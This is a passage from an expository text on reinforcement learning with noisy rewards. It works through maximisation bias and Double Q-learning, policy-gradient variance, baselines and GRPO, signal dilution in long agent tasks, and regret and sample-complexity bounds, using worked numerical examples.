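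The bias is also smaller when the options share some of their errors. For example, two equally good options might each have an estimate that is too high or too low by 1, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the larger one is too high by 0.5 on average. If the errors are always the same, the two estimates are always equal, so choosing the larger one doesn't favor positive errors, and it is right on average.

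Choosing the option with the highest estimate can still be a sound decision. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, stresses that the naive estimate of the value is too optimistic even when the decisions are sound. With ten equal options, for example, every choice is as good as any other. Gelman considers a decision tree in which chance determines the situation and the decision maker then picks the option that looks best there. Averaging over the situations does not remove the bias, because the estimate is too high on average in each of them. A Q-learning target has the same structure, with a maximum over actions inside an average over next states.

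Smith and Winkler correct for this by combining each estimate with a prior distribution of the true values, which pulls extreme estimates back towards the middle. Suppose the success rates of many options are known to scatter around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05. After 20 tries, chance adds five times as much variance to the averages as real differences do, so the adjusted estimate should keep only a sixth of an average's distance from 0.5. An average of 0.67 becomes 0.53. After 500 tries, it should keep five sixths of the distance, so an average of 0.60 becomes 0.58. The adjustment reverses the order of these two options and favours the one with more evidence. However, it depends on the prior, and Ben-Haim asks where a decision maker would get one.

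### How the bias spreads through Q-learning

In a bandit problem, an inflated estimate may do little harm, but Q-learning puts the inflated maximum into the target for the previous state, where it can change a decision. Suppose an agent can enter one of two rooms. The first contains a single option that always gives a reward of 0.6, and the second contains the ten options that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.5. Without discounting, the first room is worth 0.6 and the second 0.5. After 20 tries of each option, the second room looks worth 0.67. It keeps looking better, on average, until the agent has tried each of the ten options about 60 times.

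The bias can change the ranking of actions because it is uneven. It is larger where the agent has more options to compare, where the options are closer in value, and where the estimates are noisier.

Thrun and Schwartz analysed this effect thirteen years before Smith and Winkler named the optimizer's curse. They assumed that a neural network's errors are independent and spread evenly between −ε and ε. If a state has m equally good actions, the largest estimate is then too high by

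c = ε × (m − 1)/(m + 1)

on average, and the target is too high by γc. With five actions and ε = 0.1, c is 0.067.

The excess can also build up from one state to the next. In a task where the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal, the correct values fall by a factor of γ with every step away from the goal, and the agent finds its way by moving to states with higher values. If each update adds the full bias, the value one step further back is γ(1 + c) instead of γ. This is less than 1 only if γ is below 1/(1 + c), or about 0.94 in the example. No policy can earn more than 1, but with γ = 0.98 the values rise towards 3.3 with distance from the goal, so the agent has no reason to approach it.

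That is a worst case, and Thrun and Schwartz acknowledge that real errors are rarely independent. They also considered a milder case in which all later values on the path are already correct and only one update is biased. Even then, for a path of 60 steps with five actions, learning would fail if ε were above about 0.009. In their experiments, a simulated robot had to steer around an obstacle to a goal. Their most successful method learned well at moderate discount factors but failed completely at 0.98 and above. One of the less successful networks often overestimated the correct values by 10 or more, in a task where the largest reward was 1.

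Tabular Q-learning can also overestimate badly. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt trained it on roulette. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, almost all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walk away, which was worth $0. After 100,000 rounds, each of which updated every action, Q-learning with step sizes of 1/n valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67, so the learned policy would have kept betting.

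Every bet leads back to the same table, so an early lucky streak on one bet raises the targets for all of them. The discount factor was 0.95, so each target includes 95% of any excess in the maximum estimate. With step sizes of 1/n, more than half of an early excess remains after 100,000 updates, even if no new bias arises. With 1/n^0.8, about a tenth remains. In the experiment, these larger steps brought the estimates down to about $9.60, still far above the true value of a bet.

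This is also why maximisation bias differs from the deliberate optimism that some algorithms use for exploration. Deliberate optimism raises the value of actions the agent has rarely tried and fades as evidence accumulates. In the roulette example, maximisation bias remained even after the agent had tried every bet 100,000 times.

### Choosing with one estimate and scoring with another

The bias arises because the same lucky rewards both select an action and determine its value. Van Hasselt's remedy is to use separate data for the two jobs. Double Q-learning keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and each experience updates only one of them, chosen at random. To update Q₁, the algorithm finds the action a* with the largest entry in Q₁ for the next state, but takes its value from Q₂:

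Q₁(s, a) ← Q₁(s, a) + α × (r + γQ₂(s′, a*) − Q₁(s, a)).

The update for Q₂ is the same with the tables swapped. An action that was lucky in the data for Q₁ is no more likely than any other to have been lucky in the data for Q₂. With the ten equal options, the learner can use half of its tries to pick the best-looking option and the other half to estimate that option's value. That estimate averages 0.5, the true value.

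When the options differ, the method underestimates the maximum. Suppose a learner tries Options A and B twice each, and their true values are 0.6 and 0.5. If the learner averages both tries of each option and takes the larger average, it gets 0.74 on average. If it uses the first tries to choose and the second tries to score, it picks A 55% of the time, as in the earlier example, and gets 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.555 on average. This is closer to 0.6 but too low, because the learner sometimes picks the worse option and then values it correctly. Van Hasselt proves this in general. The expected estimate is a weighted average of the true values of the options the learner might pick, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

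Both tables converge to Q* under conditions similar to those for Q-learning, because wrong choices become rarer as data accumulates. In roulette, Double Q-learning came much closer to the true values than Q-learning did and showed no significant underestimation. Van Hasselt also tested it on a small grid where each step gave a random reward of −12 or +10, averaging −1, and reaching the goal gave 5. Double Q-learning earned much more reward than Q-learning, but after 10,000 steps its estimate for the starting state was not much closer to the correct value of 0.36. A policy can be good even when its value estimates are poor, if they rank the actions correctly.

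Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, applied the idea to DQN. Their version, Double DQN, uses the current network to select the action and DQN's existing target network to estimate its value, so it needs no additional network. To measure the bias, they compared the estimates with the discounted returns that the finished policies collected. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 Atari games they tested.

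These games are deterministic, so noisy rewards could not have caused the overestimation. "Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" shows that estimation errors of any origin are enough. If m actions have the same true value, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero but have a mean square of C > 0, the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With two actions and errors of +0.1 and −0.1, for example, it is 0.1 too high. Zero-mean reward noise is therefore only one source of the bias, and removing it would not eliminate the bias. Optimizing a policy against a learned reward model produces a related selection effect.

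Double DQN reduced the overestimation and usually improved play. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. When episodes began from positions taken from human play, it rose from 47.5% to 88.4%. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell during training when its estimates began to rise sharply, while Double DQN was much more stable. This is good evidence that the bias was damaging the policies, since the two algorithms differed only in how they computed the target. But the effect varied by game. The score rose from 70% to 180% in Asterix but fell from 63% to 21% in Centipede, and in Pong DQN played optimally despite slightly inflated estimates.

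The separation in Double DQN is incomplete because the target network is an older copy of the network that selects the action. The two share many errors, and they are identical right after each refresh. Van Hasselt and colleagues reduced the overlap by refreshing the copy every 30,000 steps instead of every 10,000. Together with less random exploration and a small change to the network, this raised the median score to 116.7% in games begun from human starting positions. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) returned to the original design by training two separate value functions that share some layers. Their algorithm overestimated less than Double DQN and outperformed it in 47 of 57 Atari games.

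## How can a policy be improved directly from noisy returns?

Q-learning's maximisation bias comes from taking the highest of several estimates, which policy gradient methods never do. These methods treat the policy as a function with adjustable parameters θ and change θ in whichever direction raises the expected return V(π). In a language model, θ is the network's weights. PPO, which trained the simulated robots in the noise experiments above, is a policy gradient method.

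The direction for improving the policy comes from the gradient ∇V(π), which lists the slope of V(π) with respect to each parameter. V(π) is unknown, so its gradient can't be calculated directly, and a reward from a human rater has no formula to differentiate. But the agent can draw unbiased samples of the gradient, just as each sampled return is an unbiased sample of V(π).

### Sampling the gradient

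Take a task with one step. The expected return is the sum over all actions of π(a) × r(a), where r(a) is the action's mean reward. Only π(a) depends on θ, so the gradient is the sum of ∇π(a) × r(a). This still requires the mean reward of every action. But the rule for differentiating a logarithm gives ∇π(a) = π(a) × ∇log π(a), and the sum becomes an average:

∇V(π) = sum over a of π(a) × r(a) × ∇log π(a) = E[ r × ∇log π(a) ], with a chosen by π.

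To sample the right-hand side, the agent acts once and multiplies the reward by ∇log π(a), which statisticians call the score. The score points in the direction that increases the probability of action a, and the agent can compute it exactly from its own policy.

In a longer task, the probability of a whole run is a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. The logarithm turns the product into a sum. The environment's terms do not depend on θ, so their gradients are zero, and what remains is

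∇V(π) = E[ R × (∇log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + ∇log π(a_H | s_H)) ],

where R is the sampled return. The agent therefore needs no model of the environment. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, presented a class of algorithms called REINFORCE that work this way. After each run, they move θ a small step along the sampled gradient. A common refinement multiplies each score only by the rewards that come after the action, since an action cannot change earlier rewards. This removes some noise and leaves the average as it was.

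The guarantee is weaker than the one for tabular Q-learning. Following the gradient can lead to a policy that no small change would improve, even though a very different policy would earn more.

### The two options again

Let the agent choose Option A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that θ = 0 gives a 50:50 policy. Its expected return is 0.5 + 0.1 × p, and the slope of p is p × (1 − p). At 50:50, the true gradient is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The score is 1 − p = 0.5 after choosing A and −p = −0.5 after choosing B, which leaves only three possible samples:

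| What happens | Probability | Sampled gradient |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks A and it pays | 0.30 | +0.5 |
| The agent picks B and it pays | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| The chosen option pays nothing | 0.45 | 0 |

The average is 0.15 − 0.125 = 0.025, which is the true gradient, but no single sample is close to it. The standard deviation is about 0.37, or 15 times the gradient. Averaging n samples divides the standard deviation by √n, so it takes about 220 samples to reduce it to the size of the gradient. Even then, the averaged gradient points towards the worse option about one time in six.

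The figure of 220 is the noise-to-signal ratio, which is the variance of one sample divided by the square of the true gradient. It equals the number of independent samples whose average has a standard error equal in size to the true gradient.

*Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) simulates a similar problem with noisier rewards. The two options have average rewards of −0.5 and +0.5, each with a standard deviation of 5. For a 50:50 policy, the true gradient is 0.25. The 1,000 REINFORCE samples averaged 0.20 and had a variance of 5.99, about 96 times the square of the true gradient.

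### Baselines

In the example, every payout from B makes B more likely, and A becomes more likely over time only because it pays slightly more often. The learner can remove much of this fluctuation by subtracting a baseline b from the return, so that the sample becomes (r − b) × ∇log π(a). A return then makes the chosen option more likely only if it exceeds b.

This does not bias the gradient, provided that b does not depend on the action. The baseline changes the average sample by −b × E[∇log π(a)], and

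E[∇log π(a)] = sum over a of π(a) × ∇π(a)/π(a) = ∇(sum over a of π(a)) = ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero. This holds in each state separately, so b can differ from state to state.

With b = 0.55, the average reward of the 50:50 policy, the four possible samples are +0.225 and −0.275 for A and −0.225 and +0.275 for B. Their mean is still 0.025, but the standard deviation falls to 0.25, so about 100 samples are enough instead of 220. The reduction is much larger if a designer adds 10 to every reward. The ranking of the options and the true gradient stay the same, but REINFORCE needs about 44,600 samples without a baseline and about 100 with a baseline of 10.55.

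*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) describes the policy's expected return from the current state as the baseline that gives the lowest variance. This is exactly right for the 50:50 policy. For a policy that picks A 90% of the time, the best baseline is 0.51 and the expected return is 0.59, but using 0.59 raises the variance by less than 3%.

The return minus this baseline is an estimate of the action's advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), where both values assume that the agent keeps following its current policy. The advantage compares an action with the policy's average return from s, which the agent can estimate without knowing π*, whereas the shortfall gap(s, a) defined earlier compares it with the best action available.

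PPO estimates the baseline with a critic, a second network trained alongside the policy. For a language model, the critic is typically as large as the model, and it is hard to train well. Xu and Ding replace the critic with a running success rate for each prompt, which discounts old results faster when the policy is changing quickly. In their training runs, this baseline cut the variance of the raw rewards by nearly half. Removing it sharply reduced accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems.

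### How GRPO gets a baseline from a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, avoids the critic by comparing several responses to the same prompt:

1. The model writes G responses to one prompt, for example eight.
2. The grader gives each response a reward.
3. The algorithm calculates the mean and the standard deviation of the G rewards.
4. It assigns each response the advantage (reward − mean) / standard deviation.
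5. It makes every token (a word or part of a word) in a response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to its size.

Full implementations also limit how far one update can move the policy, and may add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

If two of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets 2.65 and the others get −0.38.

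The group mean includes the response's own reward, so it depends on the action and the proof above does not quite apply. Before the division, this only scales the average gradient by 1 − 1/G, or 7/8 for a group of eight, without changing its direction. A variant called RLOO avoids this scaling by averaging only the other responses' rewards.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a larger effect. In a big group, it multiplies each prompt's gradient by about 1/√(p × (1 − p)), where p is now the model's success rate on that prompt. The factor is 2 at a success rate of 50%, 3.3 at 10% and 10 at 1%. GRPO therefore gives very hard and very easy prompts more weight than they have in V(π), and its average update across many prompts can point in a somewhat different direction from ∇V(π).

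When all the rewards in a group are identical, each one equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. With success rate p and group size G, this happens with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. At a 10% success rate, 43% of groups of eight contain only failures, and at 1%, 92% do. Easy prompts cause the same problem. At a 90% success rate, 43% of groups of eight contain only successes.

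Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. With groups of eight responses, the share of responses in groups whose rewards were all identical rose from roughly 60% to over 80% during training. One remedy is to keep generating responses until the group contains both a success and a failure. If the success rate is p, this takes 1/(p × (1 − p)) − 1 responses on average, or about 10 when p is 10% and 100 when p is 1%.

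Using a prompt's running success rate as the baseline requires only one response per prompt. If that rate is 10%, a failure gets an advantage of −0.1 and a success gets 0.9 before scaling, so every response contributes to the update. On five sets of competition problems, a majority vote over 32 answers was correct 63.8% of the time with this method and 60.4% with GRPO. The average accuracy of single answers was almost the same, at 56.0% and 55.7%. The method also trains more often on prompts whose outcome is uncertain, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the baseline.

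### What noise in the rewards adds

So far, the randomness in the samples has come only from chance payouts and random choices. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, studied how REINFORCE behaves when the recorded rewards are noisy too. They focused on agents that train inside a learned simulation, where a learned model supplies the rewards, but their theorem also applies to ordinary training.

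Suppose each observed reward is the true reward plus an error with mean zero and variance σ², and the errors are independent of one another and of what the agent did. The learner averages the gradient over K runs of H steps each, with discount factor γ. The theorem states that the average gradient is still correct and that

variance with noise ≤ variance without noise + σ² × H × W² / (K × (1 − γ)²),

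where W² is the average, over runs, of the largest squared score in the run. The proof fixes one run and considers only the errors. The scores are then constants, and each error that they multiply averages zero, so the errors add nothing to the mean. They do add variance, in proportion to σ², and averaging over K runs divides this extra variance by K.

In the two-option example, suppose a faulty meter reads 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low with equal probability. This error has a variance of 0.25. The score multiplies the error by 0.5 or −0.5, which adds 0.0625 to the variance of each sample. With the baseline of 0.55, this doubles the noise-to-signal ratio from about 100 to about 200, so the agent needs twice as much data to learn the same thing.

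Timor and colleagues also prove the corresponding result for systematic error. The mean squared error of the gradient estimate is then

(variance of one sample) / K + (length of the gradient of the expected total error)².

Only the first term shrinks as K grows. The second term depends on how the expected error changes with the policy, so an error that is the same for every policy adds nothing to it. But with the earlier grader that favours B, the observed gradient for a 50:50 policy is (0.60 − 0.65) × 0.25 = −0.0125, while the true gradient is +0.025, so training moves the policy towards B, the worse option.

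The theorem covers plain REINFORCE. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which can magnify small errors. If eight responses all deserve a reward of 0, but a rater scores four of them 0.01 too high and four 0.01 too low, the advantages after the division are +1 and −1, as if four responses had been right and four wrong. If the errors are unrelated to the responses, these updates still cancel on average, but the group now adds noise where it would otherwise have had no effect. Graders that confuse right and wrong answers cause further problems for GRPO.

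### Many cheap labels or fewer accurate ones

Because zero-mean noise costs only variance, a developer can sometimes save money by buying noisier rewards and using more of them. Timor and colleagues reduce the choice to one quantity. If labelling a run costs c, a budget B pays for B/c runs. The variance that label noise adds is then proportional to

c × σ²(c),

the price of a label multiplied by the variance of its error at that price. The best label has the smallest product.

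They consider three cases. In the first, the error variance is proportional to 1/c^q, where c is the price of a label. The most accurate labels are best if q is above 1, and the cheapest are best if q is below 1. At q = 1, the price makes no difference. Averaging the marks of several independent paid raters gives q = 1, because two raters cost twice as much as one and halve the variance. In the second case, the variance falls linearly with price, reaching zero at a maximum price. Either extreme is then better than any label of middling price and quality. In the third, some noise remains at any price, and the cheapest labels are best.

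The rule concerns only the variance that label noise adds. The gradient is noisy even with perfect labels, and buying more runs also reduces that noise. The next table applies this to the 50:50 policy with a baseline of 0.55 and a budget of 10,000. A cheap label costs 1 and is off by 1 in either direction. An accurate label costs 10 and is off by 0.2. The true gradient is 0.025, and the last three columns give standard deviations.

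| Label | Price × error variance | Noise from label errors alone | Total noise, if runs are free | Total noise, if each run costs 20 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 1.0 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 | 0.026 |
| Accurate | 0.4 | 0.0032 | 0.0084 | 0.015 |

Timor and colleagues' rule favours the accurate label, which adds less noise. But if runs cost nothing to generate, the cheap label gives the better gradient because the budget covers 10,000 runs instead of 1,000. If each run costs 20 to generate, the budget covers only 476 runs with cheap labels and 333 with accurate ones, and the accurate label gives the better gradient. A developer therefore has to know the cost of generating a run as well as the cost of labelling it. This comparison holds only if the cheap label has no systematic error.

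### Why the signal fades near the optimum

Variance alone does not show how hard learning is, because the same amount of noise obscures a small gradient more than a large one. Roberts and Tedrake made this point in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Analysis of Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2008) and defined a signal-to-noise ratio as the expected squared movement along the true gradient divided by the expected squared movement perpendicular to it.

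They applied it to weight perturbation, a simple relative of REINFORCE. The algorithm changes all the parameters slightly at random, checks how the result changes, and moves along the random change in proportion to the improvement. With N parameters and exact measurements, the ratio is 3/(N − 1), so it is 3 with two parameters and 0.33 with ten. If the measurements are noisy, the ratio becomes

(φ + 3) / ((N − 1) × (φ + 1)), with φ = (baseline error² + noise variance) / (squared size of the random changes × squared gradient),

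where the size of the random changes means their standard deviation in each parameter. As φ grows, the ratio falls towards 1/(N − 1), which is the value for a random walk that ignores the measurements entirely. The formula suggests two remedies: a baseline equal to the expected result, and larger random changes, up to the point where they no longer reflect the local slope.

Roberts and Tedrake tested whether the ratio predicts learning by running the algorithm for 100 steps on simple bowl-shaped problems with 2 to 10 parameters, averaging 15,000 runs for each curve. Both the ratio and the progress fell steadily as they added parameters. They acknowledge that because the ratio squares the movement, it counts a step in exactly the wrong direction as signal, a flaw that matters when the noise is very large.

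The squared gradient in φ shrinks as a policy approaches an optimum, so the same measurement noise is more harmful there. The two-option example shows this effect even when the meter is exact. The baseline in the last column is the policy's own expected return.

| Probability of choosing A | Optimality gap | True gradient | Samples needed, no baseline | Samples needed, with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
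| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 219 | 98 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 566 | 284 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.00099 | 5,060 | 2,621 |

As the policy improves, it tries B less often, and the comparison between the options depends on those few tries. Each further reduction in the gap takes more data and is worth less.

Han and Yang (2026), in *Non-Uniform Noise-to-Signal Ratio in the REINFORCE Policy-Gradient Estimator*, found a more severe version in control problems. Their policies add random variation with standard deviation σ to a planned continuous action, such as a force. For systems with linear or polynomial equations, they calculated the noise-to-signal ratio exactly instead of estimating it from simulated runs, which can be misleading when there are few runs.

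For a linear system, the ratio grows as 1/σ² when σ is small. The policy's score is the deviation from the plan divided by σ², and a typical deviation is about σ, so a typical score is about 1/σ. As σ shrinks, each gradient sample gets larger, but the true gradient does not. The optimal policy in these problems is deterministic, so the ratio grows without limit as the policy approaches it. If the policy leaves the system unstable, the variance also grows exponentially with the length of the task.

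Han and Yang then trained policies to bring a moving object to rest at a target over 30 steps. Learning was smooth with exact gradients, but with sampled gradients it went well at first and then began to oscillate near the optimum, where the ratio was high. On a second system, training with small batches sometimes collapsed after one inaccurate gradient made σ much smaller, which made the next gradients even noisier. Larger batches delayed the collapse, and exact gradients prevented it. Since the three versions differed only in the precision of their gradients, this is strong evidence that sampling noise caused the collapse. The exact calculations cover only small systems, but the estimated ratio also rose near the optimum for a simulated pendulum with a neural network policy.

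A perfect baseline can prevent the blow-up in Han and Yang's linear problems, because it cancels the part of the return that depends only on the starting state. Any baseline error that does not shrink with σ brings the blow-up back. Noise in the recorded rewards has the same effect, because no baseline can predict it. In the theorem of Timor and colleagues, this appears as the factor W², which grows as 1/σ². Developers often add a bonus for randomness, which keeps σ above zero. The bonus also changes the objective, so the best policy under the new objective is not exactly the one with the highest expected return.

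### Routine steps in long tasks

Long tasks add a different source of noise. A coding agent fixing a bug may make only a few decisions that matter, such as which file to change. Most of the other turns are routine, and it makes little difference whether the agent runs one test or the whole suite. GRPO gives every turn in a run the same advantage, so after a success it reinforces the routine choices along with the important ones.

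*Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) calls this signal dilution. If a choice doesn't affect the return, its score multiplied by the advantage averages zero, for the same reason that a baseline adds no bias. In any single run, though, the product is usually not zero. Suppose the agent in the two-option example must also choose heads or tails at random 50 times in every round, with no effect on the reward. With the baseline of 0.55, each of these extra choices adds as much variance to the whole gradient as the choice between A and B does, so the noise-to-signal ratio rises from about 100 to about 5,000.

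The alternative is to estimate a separate advantage for each turn with a critic. A perfect critic assigns zero advantage to every routine turn, so these turns add no noise. Pernot and Retault define decision density, ρ, as the fraction of turns that can affect the return. If the number of important turns stays fixed and the agent takes more routine ones, the variance of the GRPO-style gradient grows in proportion to 1/ρ. The turn-by-turn method's signal-to-noise ratio, the gradient divided by its standard deviation, therefore exceeds that of the GRPO-style method by a factor that grows as 1/√ρ. Routine turns cause this problem, so a long task in which every turn can affect the return does not have it.

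They tested the prediction in an artificial task called Diluted Doors. The agent has to pick the correct door at a few points, and between these points it takes an adjustable number of steps that make no difference. The policy was a small transformer, the type of network that language models use. When every step mattered, the turn-by-turn gradient had a signal-to-noise ratio 2.3 times that of the GRPO-style gradient. When only one step in 51 mattered, it was 17.4 times as high. The measured exponent of ρ was −0.508, compared with the predicted −0.5.

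The effect on training was smaller. When every step was important, both methods needed about the same number of updates to reach a mean reward of 0.9. When one step in 51 was important, the GRPO-style method needed 2.1 times as many updates. This comparison doesn't count the additional simulated runs used for the critic's estimates, which started from each state the agent visited.

A real critic's mistakes put noise back into the routine turns. If its errors average out and add variance v per turn, the advantage of the turn-by-turn method grows only as 1/√(ρ + v), so lowering the decision density ρ stops helping once v is larger than ρ. Pernot and Retault did not run experiments on real language model agents, and nobody has measured ρ for such agents. The 1/√ρ law is best read as an upper limit on what a critic could gain.

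Noisy intermediate rewards make it even harder to credit the right action. Ramesh and colleagues studied a 50-step task in which only the first action matters. That action changes the final reward by 0.04, while the sum of the random rewards on the other steps has a standard deviation of about 0.7. Their method trains a model to estimate in hindsight, from a given reward, how likely the agent was to have chosen each action. It then spreads the credit over all the actions according to these probabilities. If a reward is pure noise, it contains no information about the action, so the hindsight probabilities equal the policy's own and the scores cancel. In their two-option problem, a perfect hindsight model cut the variance of the gradient from 5.99 to 0.11.

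With a learned model, the benefit depended on the task. In one game, the agent had to position a paddle in the first 4 of 39 steps to catch a falling fruit, and then received random rewards of +1.5 or −1.5. A standard method with a critic failed almost completely, while the hindsight method did well. When the random rewards were +0.5 or −0.5, the critic method did better in nearly every version of the game. It was also far better at landing a simulated spacecraft. In that task, useful rewards follow each action closely and depend on several things at once, which may make it hard for a hindsight model to identify which action earned them.

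## How many noisy rewards does it take to find a near-optimal policy?

The amount of data a learner needs depends mainly on how small a difference in value it has to detect. Suppose it tries Options A and B from the two-armed bandit n times each and compares the averages. A single reward has a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for B. The difference between the averages therefore has a variance of 0.49/n and a standard deviation, or standard error, of 0.7/√n. The true difference is 0.1, and it equals two standard errors when

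0.1 = 2 × 0.7/√n, which gives n = (1.4/0.1)² = 196.

After 196 tries of each option, the learner picks the worse one about 2% of the time. Halving the gap between the options' average rewards roughly quadruples the number of tries needed for the same error rate, because the calculation squares the gap.

| Situation | A and B appear to pay | Gap | Tries of each option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original options | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.10 | 196 |
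| A succeeds only 55% of the time | 0.55 and 0.50 | 0.05 | 796 |
| Grader with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives (J = 0.7) | 0.52 and 0.45 | 0.07 | 406 |
| Meter that reads 0.5 too high or too low | 0.60 and 0.50 | 0.10 | 396 |

The faulty grader doubles the number of tries needed by shrinking the gap, and the faulty meter doubles it by adding variance. Increasing confidence takes fewer extra tries than increasing precision. With 441 tries of each original option, the gap equals three standard errors and the error rate falls to about 0.1%.

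### Deciding what to try

A learner can't calculate the right number of tries in advance because the gap is unknown. Trying B 196 times adds 19.6 to the regret. If B succeeded only 10% of the time, the same 196 tries would add 98, although a few would have been enough to reject it.

Always choosing the option with the higher average is also risky. If A fails and B succeeds on their first tries, which happens 20% of the time, the learner will never return to A, because A's average stays at 0 and B's stays above 0.

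Upper-confidence-bound rules avoid this by adding a bonus for uncertainty. One version, called UCB1, comes from a 2002 paper by Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer. After trying every option once, the learner chooses the option with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times it has tried that option. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a fixed number of tries, the chance that an option's true mean lies above this value is at most 1/t⁴. Suppose A fails in round 1 and B succeeds in round 2:

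| Round | A: average + bonus | B: average + bonus | Choice | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 + 1.18 = 1.18 | 1 + 1.18 = 2.18 | B | 0 |
| 4 | 0 + 1.48 = 1.48 | 0.50 + 1.05 = 1.55 | B | 1 |
| 5 | 0 + 1.67 = 1.67 | 0.67 + 0.96 = 1.63 | A | 1 |
| 6 | 0.50 + 1.27 = 1.77 | 0.67 + 1.04 = 1.70 | A | 1 |

A's bonus grows while A goes untried, until the learner tries it again in round 5. Over time the learner tries B less often. A rough calculation that ignores chance variation gives about 250 tries of B in the first 1,000 rounds and 1,700 in the first 100,000. The regret is then about 25 after 1,000 rounds and 170 after 100,000, so a hundred times as many rounds produce only about seven times the regret.

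### Logarithmic and square-root regret

Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that no generally reliable algorithm can do much better than this. Their bound covers every algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than any power of the number of rounds T, whatever the options' success rates. As T becomes large, such an algorithm must try B on average at least

ln T / KL times, where KL = 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204.

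KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how quickly data from B rule out a success rate of 0.6. The algorithm has to allow for the possibility that B is slightly better than A but has been unlucky. After n tries of B, the probability of such bad luck is roughly e^(−n × KL). Wrongly abandoning B could lose an amount of reward proportional to T, so the algorithm has to keep trying B until this probability falls to about 1/T, which takes ln T / KL tries.

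In the example, this comes to 49 × ln T tries and a regret of 4.9 × ln T. For T = 100,000, that is 564 tries, about a third of the estimate for UCB1. For success rates near one half, the KL divergence is about twice the squared gap, so the number of tries again scales with the inverse square of the gap.

Another well-known result seems to contradict this logarithmic growth. For any algorithm and any T, there is a pair of options on which the expected regret is at least a constant times √T. With K options, the lower bound is of order √(KT).

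Lai and Robbins fix the gap and let T grow, while the worst-case bound fixes T and takes the gap that produces the most regret in that many rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, a gap of 0.001 can't add more than 10 to the regret, even if the learner always chooses the worse option. A gap of 0.1 is large enough to detect early. The gaps that produce the most regret are of order 1/√T, or roughly 0.01 to 0.03 here. They are too small to detect quickly but large enough for the regret to add up. With a hundred times as many rounds, the worst gap is about ten times smaller and the regret about ten times larger. If the gap then stays fixed as the rounds continue, the regret eventually slows to logarithmic growth.

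### Tasks with many steps

For longer tasks, theorists often look for a probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee, which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm finds a policy with an optimality gap of at most ε within a stated number of episodes. In the bandit, about 200 tries of each option give roughly this guarantee with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.02. If the two options' expected rewards differ by less than 0.1, either option is acceptable.

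Suppose a task has S states, A actions in each state, and H steps per episode, with every reward between 0 and 1. The minimax rate is the number of episodes that the best algorithm needs on the hardest task of that size. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is

S × A × H³ / ε².

Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, proved that no algorithm can do better on every task. Their proof uses a task that behaves like a bandit with a very large number of options:

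- The agent begins in a waiting state and chooses when to leave it.
- It then walks down a branching tree to one of many end states and chooses an action there.
- Each choice leads with probability 1/2 to a good state, which pays 1 per step for the rest of the episode, and otherwise to a bad state, which pays nothing.
- One secret combination of departure time, end state and action raises the chance of reaching the good state by a small amount, x.

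There are about H × S × A combinations to test. The good state gives a total reward of about H, so the secret combination raises the expected return by about H × x. To find a policy within ε of the best, the agent must detect a difference in probability of about x = ε/H. By the inverse-square law, this takes about H²/ε² tries of each combination. Multiplying by the number of combinations gives a total of about SAH³/ε² tries.

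One of the three factors of H therefore comes from having to find the right time step. If the environment's dynamics are the same at every step, this factor disappears and the lower bound is of order SAH²/ε². The next table gives both bounds for a task with 10 states and 4 actions.

| Steps per episode | Allowed gap ε | Dynamics change with the step | Dynamics stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 320,000 | 16,000 |
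| 20 | 0.1 | 32 million | 1.6 million |
| 40 | 1 | 2.56 million | 64,000 |

The omitted constants and logarithms can be large, so these figures are better for comparing tasks than for planning a training run.

*Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proved that an algorithm can reach the H³ rate for every ε. The algorithm estimates the environment's rewards and transitions, adds a bonus to whatever it has rarely tried, and plans as if these optimistic values were correct. Its regret over K episodes is at most of order √(SAH³K), the many-step counterpart of the bandit's √(KT).

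Earlier algorithms matched this regret only after a long initial period. UCBVI, published in 2017, needed about S³AH³ episodes, or 32 million for the task with 20 steps. One difficulty was the size of the full table of transition probabilities, which has S² × A entries for every step. Learning every entry would seem to require a number of episodes that grows with S², but planning requires only the average value of the next state.

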